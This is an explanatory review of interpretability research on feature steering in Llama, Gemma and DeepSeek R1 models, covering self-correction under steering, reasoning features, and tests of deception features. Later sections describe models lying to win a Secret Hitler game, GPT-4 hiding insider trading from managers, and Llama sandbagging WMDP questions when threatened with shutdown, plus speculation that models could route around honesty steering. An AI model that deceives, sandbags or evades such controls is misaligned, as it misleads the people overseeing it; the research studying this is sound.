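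The researchers, mostly at the company AE Studio, ran the same experiment on five models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used Goodfire's dictionaries for the Llamas and Google's for the Gemmas. The experiment used 38 questions on everyday skills, such as how to add fractions, fold a fitted sheet or write a business plan. Without steering, each model's average score was between 87.8 and 91.8.

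The researchers wanted features plainly unrelated to the question, so for each question they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer. Where labels were available, they also dropped the more abstract half, because a drift into Hawaiian tourism is easier to notice than a drift into diplomatic refusals. They then picked features at random from the rest and added each one's direction to the model's activations at every token as it wrote.

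Some features need stronger steering than others before an answer goes wrong, so the researchers set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts to average 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response into attempts and scored them. It counted a new attempt only where Llama explicitly started again, with a phrase like "let me try again".

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In 3.8% of responses, it also improved on its first attempt. The smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in under 1%. Gemma 2 2B restarted only five times in 4,948 responses.

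Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. At the stated 2,500 or so responses per model, that total would cover about three models, not five. But even 2,500 responses from Llama 3.3 70B with no restarts would put its true unsteered rate below about 0.12%, so steering clearly causes the restarts.

Four other judging models, from OpenAI, Alibaba, Anthropic and Google, regraded 1,000 of the responses. The judges agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt, and all gave Llama 3.3 70B the highest rate.

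The 3.8% excludes recoveries that the model doesn't announce. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that looked for gradual returns to the topic, and had a person rate 40 of the same responses blind. Where the judge gave 8 or more out of 10, the person's average was 3.3, and some of those answers had never gone off topic. The researchers therefore left this judge out of their results. Goodfire's pirate test had no such check against human ratings.

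Restarts depend heavily on steering strength. In a separate run that applied the same ten strengths to every feature, successful restarts peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the one that brought average scores down to 30. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering made it repeat itself. (DeepSeek R1 also sometimes returns to its normal behaviour when researchers steer it too strongly.) The 3.8% rate therefore depends on tuning each feature to a strength at which the model can recover, and it would be wrong to expect the same rate from arbitrary steering.

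### A prompt that helps and 26 features that matter

Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer much more often when the researchers added an instruction to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting. Restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses, and successful ones from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts led to a better answer in both cases. First attempts scored about the same with and without the instruction, so it didn't prevent the drift.

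The researchers also looked for features involved in restarting. They took Llama's normal answers to the 38 questions and shuffled them, so that each question was paired with the answer to a different question. Goodfire's Ember service then found 26 features that behaved differently on the matched and mismatched pairs. When the researchers set all 26 to zero during steering, successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from about 185 responses to about 137. First attempts were no worse. Switching off random features that were equally active did not lower the restart rate, which was 4.2%.

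So these features contribute to restarting, but most restarts still happen without them. They also don't seem to be dedicated to detecting off-topic answers. Only 14 of the 26 fired significantly more on mismatched answers, and one fired much more on matched ones. Their labels include "Technical term definition transitions" and hesitation in speech. An early version of the paper called them off-topic detectors and reported evidence of dedicated consistency-checking circuits. The later version calls them "self-correction-associated" and does not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

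The researchers had found the features with the same 38 questions they used to test them, so they repeated the test on 20 new questions in subjects such as biology and history. With all 26 features switched off, successful restarts fell from 12 to nine in about 240 responses per condition (5.0% to 3.8%), which could easily be chance. Switching off only the 18 features that leaned towards mismatched answers left eight successful restarts, and switching off only the other eight features left seven. Switching off all 26 should have done at least as much as switching off some of them, so these small differences are probably noise, and the evidence for the 26 features comes almost entirely from the original questions.

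### Noticing the drift and resisting it

Llama 3.3 70B may correct itself because it reads what it has just written, and the text is obviously off topic. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model detects the interference in its own activations. To test it, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of answers that had gone wrong under steering, then turned steering off and had the same model continue them as its own answers.

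The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on how much off-topic text it received. Under continuous steering on the same questions, it restarted in only 2% to 3%. Off-topic text alone can therefore set off a restart, and steering seems to make one less likely. Restarts also improved the answer less often under steering, about half the time compared with about 95% without it. The steered figures are approximate because the researchers hadn't kept the counts for each length of text.

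So the model needs no special access to its internal state to detect the drift. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the steering still acts on every token. Perhaps a model that has written a few sensible sentences continues in the same way. To test this, the researchers compared three conditions for each of 447 successful restarts, with steering on throughout the scored text.

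| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 8.7 |
| on-topic text written without steering, as long as the text after the real restart | 30.4 |
| the model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own restart raised it by about 46, so recent context accounts for roughly half of the gain. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could guide the model better than generic on-topic text, or from an internal process that the restart triggers.

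Selection may also account for some of the rest. The 447 restarts were chosen because the answer had improved, while the other two conditions used fresh continuations that could turn out well or badly. A fairer comparison would restart the model from its own correction many times and average all the results, including the failures. The experiment is good evidence that context helps, but weaker evidence that the model actively resists steering.

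McKenzie and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples that wandered off topic, admitted it and then answered properly, and the researchers trained the model only on the part from the admission onwards. The model restarted its answers more often when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. The researchers caution that they tried only one training method, without steering during training, and that a different one might work.

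Llama 3.3 70B is the largest of the five models, but it also differs from the Gemmas in architecture and from all four others in training. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't tell whether size, architecture or training is the explanation. They also don't know whether restarts would interfere with steering meant for safety, such as steering against lying.

### Steering at layer 33 with a dictionary from layer 50

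Goodfire trained its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B on layer 50, but McKenzie and colleagues added its directions at layer 33. They report that this gave better results and restarts that were easier to interpret, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves the model more layers in which to correct itself. They acknowledge that choosing a layer because it gave better results could introduce bias, though they chose it before the main experiments with the 26 features. They steered all the other models at the layer their dictionary was trained on.

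| Model | Dictionary's layer | Steered at | Depth | Layers left | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 33 | 41% | about 47 | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 22 | 48% | about 24 | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 19 | 59% | about 13 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 26 | 62% | about 16 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 16 | 62% | about 10 | under 1% |

Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself most, but it was also steered earliest, 41% of the way through its layers, which left roughly twice as many later layers as in any other model. If later layers do the correcting, some of its advantage could come from where the researchers steered. Their work on Gemma 2 27B is consistent with this. They tried layers 22 and 34, found more restarts at layer 22, and used that layer. Steering Llama 3.1 8B at about layer 13, also 41% of the way through, would show how much of the gap depends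 on depth, as would publishing the rate for Llama 3.3 70B at layer 50.

The mismatch also makes it less certain what the features mean. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction d added at layer 33 is still there at layer 50 unless something cancels it. With strength α, the vector at layer 50 becomes

x'₅₀ = x₅₀ + αd + Δ

where Δ is the change in what the 17 layers in between write, now that their input is different. If Δ is small, the result is close to ordinary steering at layer 50. If those layers react strongly, the model at layer 50 may be in a state that no longer corresponds to the feature's label. Running the dictionary's encoder at layer 50 during steering would show whether the intended feature had risen, and which others had risen with it.

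Directions may carry over between layers. *Group-SAE* (2024), which trains dictionaries on groups of layers, relies on evidence that neighbouring layers hold much the same information. But layers 33 and 50 are far apart. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that, in Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, a dictionary trained on every layer worked more consistently across layers than dictionaries trained on a single layer. That suggests a single-layer dictionary is less accurate on other layers, though these models are much smaller than Llama.

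Reading a feature's strength at the wrong layer is riskier than adding its direction there, because the encoder's thresholds fit the vectors of layer 50 and could give misleading strengths at layer 33. McKenzie and colleagues didn't need to read strengths when steering, since they added a fixed amount. Switching off the 26 features does require reading them, and their formula for it doesn't specify the layer. This would be an ordinary use of the dictionary at layer 50, but at layer 33 it might remove features other than the ones the labels describe.

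The restarts don't depend on the dictionary. The researchers also made steering vectors without one, by running the titles of 200 random Wikipedia articles through Llama 3.3 70B, recording the activations at the steering layer and subtracting the average. They report results for 62 of these vectors, which produced successful restarts in 3.6% of 278 responses, compared with 3.8% for Goodfire's features. Self-correction therefore looks like a real behaviour of the model when steered at layer 33. But because arbitrary directions produce it about as often, the study does little to show whether Goodfire's features do what their labels predict.

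## Reasoning features and the steering of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 writes a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, before answering a question, whereas Llama 3.3 70B normally answers straight away. When Goodfire released its R1 dictionaries in April 2025, it reported two differences between steering R1 and steering models that don't reason like this. Both were early observations, and Goodfire hadn't yet systematically investigated how often they occur or why.

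### Waiting for "Okay, so"

Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a model's response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…"

In one example, Goodfire asked R1 "What is 1024 times 2?" while turning up feature 22286, labelled "Division". If the label is right, R1 should divide and answer 512 instead of 2048. Goodfire tried strengths from 0 to 10, and 5, 6 and 7 appear to have worked. The unit is again unknown, so these strengths may not be comparable with those in the pirate test. This is a good example because the label predicts a specific wrong answer, which a feature that merely confused the model would be unlikely to produce.

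Goodfire gives three pieces of evidence that the opening is special:

- More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,".
- Towards the end of the opening there are attention sinks, which are tokens with far higher average activations than normal. In other models, Goodfire finds these at the very start of a response.
- The mix of active features shifts strongly between the prompt and opening taken together, the rest of the chain of thought, and the final answer.

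Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training that it treats them as part of the prompt. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because the 95% figure covers only the first word and would be just as high if R1 treated the opening as its own output.

The attention sinks suggest another explanation. Because later layers rescale each vector, an addition of a given size has less effect on a token whose vector is very long. That could explain why steering has little effect on the sinks themselves, but it doesn't explain why steering fails when it starts before them and continues afterwards. Perhaps later tokens depend so heavily on the sinks that disturbing them affects everything that follows.

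Researchers could test Goodfire's hypothesis by starting R1's chain of thought with an unusual sentence and steering from the next token. If R1 is treating a familiar phrase as part of the prompt, steering should work immediately. If steering still fails for the first dozen tokens, the wording isn't the cause. Until someone settles this, a failed attempt to steer R1 from its first token is weak evidence against the feature.

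### When stronger steering brings back the old behaviour

Steering a model too strongly usually makes its output incoherent. With some R1 features, Goodfire found that past a certain strength the model returned to its unsteered behavior, and its output became incoherent only at even higher strengths.

In Goodfire's example, the question is "What is the meaning of life?" and feature 15072, labelled "Answer Quickly", shortens the chain of thought. The strengths that worked again appear to be 5, 6 and 7, this time on a scale from 1 to 10. A researcher who tried only 3 and 9 might conclude that the feature has no effect.

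Goodfire hypothesizes that when steering disturbs R1's activations too much, the model implicitly recognizes that it is confused and corrects course. The company suggests that reasoning training might encourage this, since reasoning models often abandon an approach that isn't working. If the effect is general, Goodfire warns, suppressing dishonest answers may take more sophisticated methods, because models could find ways around the steering.

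Llama 3.3 70B also sometimes corrects itself under steering, so reasoning training isn't necessary for every kind of recovery. Goodfire observed a different kind in R1, which recovers when it is steered more strongly.

It could also have a simpler cause. The later layers of R1 may respond to the "Answer Quickly" direction only at strengths close to those in training. Beyond that range, the direction might no longer shorten the answer, while the rest of the vector still carries the user's question. The model would then behave normally without detecting anything.

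The two explanations predict different chains of thought. If R1 corrects itself, its chain of thought should show the effect of the steering at first and recover later. If the later layers stop responding, the chain of thought should look normal from the start. Goodfire illustrates each of its two observations with one prompt and one feature, and doesn't report how many other features behaved the same way.

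### Kimi K2 Thinking

When Goodfire steered Kimi K2 Thinking partway through its reasoning, the company stressed that prompting generally changes a model's output but not the reasoning behind it. However, some prompts do affect reasoning, such as those containing the tag that makes Qwen3 models skip the chain of thought.

The written account gives no success rates and doesn't compare steering with prompting. It also doesn't mention a delayed start or a return to normal behaviour, so it's unclear whether these are specific to R1. Steering that begins in mid-thought would avoid the delayed start anyway, because the model has already written its opening by then.

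### One feature that starts step-by-step reasoning

Unlike R1 and Kimi, which reason by default, most models reason step by step when a prompt tells them to. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* tests whether strengthening a feature can replace that prompt. Researchers at the University of Virginia told six models to answer directly, without explanations, then strengthened a few features at only the first token of the reply.

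To find the features, they ran 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, through each model with two different prompts. One demanded a direct answer and the other asked for reasoning in steps. For each feature k they calculated

Δₖ = (average strength with the step-by-step prompt) − (average strength with the direct prompt)

at the first generated token. They steered with the features that had the largest differences, one at a time, and kept those that helped. For Llama 3.3 70B they chose feature 13709 in Goodfire's dictionary and steered at layer 50, where Goodfire had trained it. They raised the feature's score by 20 times its average size before applying the threshold, so the feature came on even where it had been silent.

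The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Features steered | Direct answer | Direct answer with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
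| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |

Steering a single feature was enough only for the two Llama models. In the 70B model, it lengthened the average reply from 12 to 53 tokens, compared with 268 for the step-by-step prompt. With steering, the model still got 11.2% of the questions wrong, against 3.9% with the step-by-step prompt.

Steering made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B on two other tests. On a set of logic puzzles, it scored 94.0% without steering and 93.6% with it. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it scored 41.9% without steering and 44.9% with it, a gain of about six questions out of 198. With the step-by-step prompt it scored only 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers suggest this is because GPQA depends little on multi-step reasoning.

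A length limit is a likelier reason. Llama's step-by-step replies on GPQA averaged 495 tokens, and the two Qwen models' replies averaged 508 and 510 with very little variation, as if most had been cut off at 512. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose GPQA replies averaged more than 3,500 tokens, scored 42.9% when it reasoned and 34.3% when it answered directly, so reasoning seems to help on GPQA if the model has room to finish.

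Steering may only change how the reply begins. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely first token without steering was part of an answer, such as "$" or "16". With steering it was "Let", a common way to begin an explanation. Delaying the steering by even a few tokens removed most of the benefit. Once a reply has begun with "Let", the model could write the rest of the explanation without steering. Measuring accuracy when unsteered replies are made to start with "Let" would show how much the feature adds beyond that first word.

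*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* tests in several ways whether the feature tracks more than wording. When a prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without doing any calculations, the feature was less active than with the direct prompt. Prompts such as "Think carefully before answering" activated it, although they didn't mention steps. These results show that the feature doesn't just detect connecting words.

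Across 200 questions, the feature's activity was unrelated to whether the model answered correctly (the correlation was −0.02 under the step-by-step prompt). Its correlation with the type of prompt was statistically significant but weak, at 0.14. The researchers conclude that the feature marks entry into a reasoning mode, not the quality of the reasoning.

They also subtracted the contributions of 25 reasoning-related features in Qwen3 4B throughout the prompt and the reply. Accuracy on GSM8K with the step-by-step prompt fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the replies stayed about as long. This suggests that the features matter to the reasoning itself. But subtracting 25 directions at every token could also damage the model in a general way, so the experiment needs a comparison with equally active random features, like the one McKenzie and colleagues ran on Llama.

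In Llama 3.1 8B, steering worked almost as well without a dictionary. A steering vector made from the two kinds of prompt raised GSM8K accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 73.3% for the feature. The dictionary helped much more in Gemma 3 4B, where accuracy was 16.2% with the vector and 74.0% with the features.

### Features that fire around "wait" and "however"

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Andrey Galichin and colleagues looked for features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that already reasons. They began by comparing R1's chains of thought with worked solutions to the same problems and choosing ten expressions that R1 used much more often, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "however" and "let me".

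These expressions help the model reason. When Galichin and colleagues blocked the 8B model from writing any of them while it was thinking, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Blocking the same number of random words lowered the score only to 48.6%.

The researchers trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on layer 19, using a billion tokens split evenly between LMSYS conversations and R1's reasoning. They then scored each feature i with

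scoreᵢ = sᵢ(near) · Hᵢ^0.7 − sᵢ(elsewhere)

Here sᵢ is the feature's share of all feature activity. "Near" means within the span from two tokens before one of the ten expressions to three tokens after it. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten expressions, so a feature that fires only around "wait" gets a low score. The researchers read examples for the 200 top-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

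The conference version reports that the dictionary explains 84.2% of the variance, while the extended version reports 68.5% at almost the same L0. The discrepancy does not affect the steering results.

For the steering tests, Galichin and colleagues added each feature at twice its highest observed strength. They first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point. They then ran further tests on those nine and on one that shortened the chain of thought, and concluded that seven of the ten gave consistent improvements.

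| | No steering | Best feature |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| MATH-500 | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| GPQA | 50.0% | 54.0% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. On AIME, the model solved 20 problems when steered with the best feature, compared with 16 at baseline. On MATH-500, the gain was 11 problems, and the researchers had picked nine of the features because they did well on that same test. With ten features and only 30 AIME problems, some would probably beat the baseline by luck. Steering with ten random features would show how often that happens.

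The paper attributes the benefit of steering to longer thinking, but that can't explain the largest gain. Feature 61104, which had the best AIME score, made the chains of thought slightly shorter than normal on all three tests. Another feature did lengthen them, by 14% to 21%.

Galichin and colleagues present better evidence that the features depend on reasoning training. They trained a dictionary on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with general text, then continued training it on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted each of the 46 features as present if the resulting dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity with that feature was at least 0.7.

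| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| base | general | 0% |
| reasoning | general | 0% |
| base | reasoning | 4% |
| reasoning | reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The base model processed the same "wait" and "hmm" as the reasoning model, yet its dictionary contained almost none of the features. If these features only detected those words, more of them should have appeared. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the dictionaries in the last row had two rounds of further training, while the one for the base model with reasoning text had only one. Reasoning training could also have rotated a word's direction enough to push it below 0.7, as the researchers acknowledge.

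### Reasoning, or the words that go with it?

Galichin and colleagues searched for features that fire near certain words, so it isn't surprising that the ones they found do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to anything else. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to fire on reasoning, not fire on other text that uses the same phrases, and keep firing when the reasoning is reworded.

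They applied this to 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning text. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted a few of those tokens into the web text. They measured the effect as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation, and called it large at 0.8 or above and negligible below 0.2.

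Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded at least weakly. The main results cover 14 of the combinations, or 1,400 features counted separately for each:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| large | 614 | 44% |
| medium | 167 | 12% |
| small | 255 | 18% |
| negligible | 364 | 26% |

A few words were enough to strongly activate many of the features, though the 45% to 90% range also includes features with small effects. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by the strongest result, which raises the counts.

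A feature that fires on inserted words may still track more than the words themselves. If someone inserts "wait" into a paragraph about gardening, a feature that represents changes of mind might also fire, because the word is good evidence of a change of mind.

The next test covered 248 of the features that had barely responded. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a hypothesis about what the feature detected and two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature. It counted if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts. The second kind was a paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the feature. It counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind.

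None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or academic phrases such as "We are given".

The result of zero could mean that the test is too hard. An adversary with ten attempts might also defeat features with undisputed meanings, since Tian and colleagues found that even well-labelled features can miss many examples of their concept. Running the procedure on features for plain subjects, such as bridges or chemistry, would show whether any feature can pass. Ma and colleagues also cut their texts to 64 tokens, which may be too short to show a model revising an earlier step.

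They offer a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. Suppose the activation during reasoning is

h = a·v + b·g

where v is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and g varies with the content of the reasoning and spreads evenly over n other directions. After the L1 penalty's usual shrinkage, the cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The reasoning content is divided into n parts, each with a typical size of b/√n, and as n grows these fall below λ/2 and disappear.

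With a = b = 1, n = 100 and λ/2 = 0.3, the cue survives with a strength of 0.7. Each part of the content is typically about 0.1, and by their bound the dictionary recovers less than 0.3% of the content's squared length. They prove a similar result for TopK, the rule that R1's mathematics dictionary appears to use. But the model assumes that reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue, and the experiments are meant largely to find out whether that is true.

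Ma and colleagues included Galichin's dictionary for the distilled 8B model in their tests. Inserting tokens activated 77 of the 100 features they selected with one set of reasoning texts and 59 of the 100 they selected with the other. They examined 40 of the remaining features, and all 40 failed. Because they chose features by their own contrast rather than Galichin's score, these results are not a direct test of the 46 features.

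Their steering experiment is small and adds little. They turned up three features in Gemma 3 12B to twice their maximum:

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons. Two of the GPQA scores were below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the steering damaged the model's answers in general. The researchers don't consider steering a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning.

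In the Virginia experiment, the same model, Gemma 3 12B, went from 18.2% to 70.9% on GSM8K. The results are compatible because that experiment used different features, for one token, on a model told not to explain itself, and because a feature can start a chain of thought without making a model better at reasoning.

Ma and colleagues accept that features like these can be useful for control. Turning up a feature that detects only "wait" can make a model write "wait", and the model then rechecks its work, as it learned to do in training. Galichin's experiment with blocked words fits this account, since the model did much worse when it couldn't write them.

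The largest model that Ma and colleagues tested has 12 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for R1's features. In Goodfire's R1 dictionary, their objection applies most to features for backtracking, which R1 marks with stock phrases. It applies less to the "Division" feature, because a particular change in the answer can be predicted from its label.

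## Whether features labelled as deception detect or prevent lying

If a feature represents deception, it should activate when the model lies, and turning it down should make the model lie less. Anthropic's evidence for the second effect came from one prompt, in which Claude 3 Sonnet admitted that it could not forget a word. Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B let outside groups test this effect in situations where lying helps the model. They found two features that separated deceivers from honest players well, but none found a deception feature they could adjust to reliably stop the model from telling a lie the researchers could check.

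### A game in which lying wins

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, based a test on the board game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. They wrote a transcript of five rounds and cast the language model as the hidden leader. In round six, two other players ask the model which side it is on. It will probably lose the game if it answers honestly, and it may win if it lies. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the incoming president can pardon the offence. Because the model's answer is either true or false, the researchers could count lies without guessing at its intentions.

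All 38 models the researchers tested lied at least once, but a model can do so without lying often. If a model lies with probability q on each trial, the chance of at least one lie in n trials is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, two lies in ten trials, and a model with that rate has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the researchers lost some records when the site HuggingChat closed. For testing features, how often a model lies matters more than whether it ever lied. A group of models that includes Llama 3.3 70B lied in 90% to 100% of trials.

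The researchers acknowledge that the game can't show that models lie spontaneously, because the prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win". All six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied at least once, so political content wasn't the cause. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet told the truth in a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, stating plainly that it was a Liar.

In the steering tests, Llama 3.3 70B played the leader of the slugs. The researchers picked more than 100 features by hand from Goodfire's labels, on themes such as deception, scheming, hidden agendas and identity, and set them to values between −1 and 1. Llama kept lying by claiming to be a snail. It lied with "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or 1. With "Deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied at −1 and became incoherent at 1. By contrast, when the researchers turned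 down a feature for bananas, Llama stopped mentioning bananas, as expected from the label.

The banana result shows that the steering tool worked, but it is an easier test because the model can avoid a topic just by choosing other words. To stop lying in this game, it has to reveal a fact that its instructions give it a strong reason to hide. A feature could make Llama somewhat more honest, but not enough to stop it from lying when it is instructed to win.

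DeLeeuw and colleagues show example answers but don't report how often Llama lied when each feature was steered. The study would probably have missed even a substantial effect. If steering lowered the rate of lying from 95% to 70%, for example, a single attempt would still produce a lie seven times in ten.

The researchers describe the setting −1 as complete suppression, but its effect on an inactive feature depends on how the tool implements it. If the tool sets the feature's strength to zero, the steering formula gives α = 0 − f(x), which is zero for any feature that wasn't active, so the model's activations don't change. If the tool instead adds a negative multiple of the feature's direction, the activations change whether or not the feature was active. Recording which of the 100 features were active while Llama lied would have shown which ones could be suppressed.

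An appendix describes three exceptions, in a note that refers to the work on Gemma, so they may not apply to Llama:

- Turning three features all the way down together occasionally prevented the lie but severely damaged the model's coherence.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

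The last case is the only one in which a label about deception predicted the effect, and the effect was to make the model less honest. The researchers also suggest that features for lying may be part of what lets the model play the game at all. If so, some of the broken answers came from successfully removing the deception.

### Silent labels in Gemma, and 149 stock-trading prompts

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that features labelled as deception seldom fire during lies, both in Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama and in Google's Gemma Scope. The inactive features they list all come from one Gemma Scope dictionary, which has about 16,000 features and was trained on a Gemma 2 model. "Deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy fired reliably.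 Their evidence on Llama comes from steering, which doesn't show whether Llama's deception features were inactive during lies.

The labels suggest one reason some features did not fire. A feature for misinformation in news contexts presumably fires on text about misinformation, and a player who claims to be a liberal isn't writing about misinformation. The secrecy feature may have fired because the prompt repeatedly mentions secret roles. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test it in games where the same model answers honestly.

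They also ran the Gemma features on examples from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of inside information from its managers. If a feature didn't activate on these examples, Gemma didn't represent the text as deceptive in the way the label describes. But Gemma was reading another model's lies, so this is weak evidence about what happens inside Gemma when it lies itself.

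For another experiment the researchers set labels aside. They combined phrases from the stock-trading study into 149 prompts and sorted a 70-billion-parameter Llama's responses into three groups: those that made the illegal trade, those that found it but didn't carry it out, and everything else, which they counted as refusals. For each feature i they then calculated

Dᵢ = |average strength on trades − average strength on refusals|

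and picked out the features with the largest differences. They also drew two-dimensional maps of the activations with t-SNE, an algorithm that, like UMAP, places similar vectors close together. The trades and the refusals formed separate clusters, with Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B as well as the one for 70B.

This is limited evidence about deception, because making an illegal trade isn't lying and a refusal may differ from a trade in obvious ways. The strongest features in the 8B dictionary had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", as one would expect if they were detecting the format of a trading order. The researchers don't report accuracy on held-out prompts. With 65,536 features and 149 prompts, many features would appear to differ between the groups by chance. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of separating the groups,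 about 65 would do so.

For the 70B result, the paper cites a compressed, 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B as the model, but Goodfire trained the dictionary on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The dictionary's features may not mean the same thing in both models.

### Recovering answers that the model was hiding

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is a convenient form of deception to study because researchers can measure what the model knows when it isn't holding back. The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* reports a small test on Llama 3.3 70B with 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The model got 58.6% right with a neutral prompt, but 15.6% when the prompt warned that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent and told it to get as many answers wrong as possible.

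The researchers picked 15 features by label. Five concerned sandbagging, deception or testing, five concerned expertise or accuracy, and five were meant to be unrelated. They steered with each at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 while the sandbagging prompt stayed in place, and measured success as

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

The most promising label in the dictionary was "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which is close to a definition of sandbagging. At −1, this feature gave a recovery of 24.7%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 26.2% (15.6 + 0.247 × 43.0).

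WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Under this formula, that score counts as a recovery of (25 − 15.6) / 43.0, or 21.9%. The table converts the main results in the same way.

| Intervention | Strength | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Random selection probability word problems" | −1 | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability…" | −1 | 24.7% | 26.2% |
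| "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" | 0.5 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Random guessing | | 21.9% | 25.0% |
| A sentence saying the model is now deployed and safe | | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The best features therefore brought the model back to about the level of guessing. On 1,000 questions, the standard error at that level is about 1.4 percentage points, so even the top score, the highest from 60 combinations of feature and strength, is within the range that guessing would often produce.

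To score as low as 15.6%, the model has to recognize right answers and avoid them. Anything that disrupts this, including random damage, would push accuracy up towards the chance level of 25%. That would explain why a feature for Japanese emoticons worked almost as well as the one for misrepresenting one's abilities. The researchers found this puzzling, though they had suggested that steering might only be adding noise. The highest score also came from a feature in their unrelated group.

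The post concludes that feature steering was less effective than adding noise to models' weights or activations in earlier experiments, but those experiments used other models and data. A reader asked for a comparison with steering by a random vector at layer 50 on the same questions. The formula also leaves out invalid answers. The researchers told readers that counting gibberish would change the results, but that refusals were too rare to matter.

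The sentence added to the prompt did restore knowledge, to 51.4%. It told the model that it was no longer being evaluated and needn't worry about a shutdown, which removed the reason for underperforming. The researchers doubt this would work on a model that sandbagged competently. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly reports that simple methods for examining a model's internals couldn't consistently distinguish sandbagging from honest poor performance, but further training reliably restored the hidden ability.

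### Turning down deception and asking about consciousness

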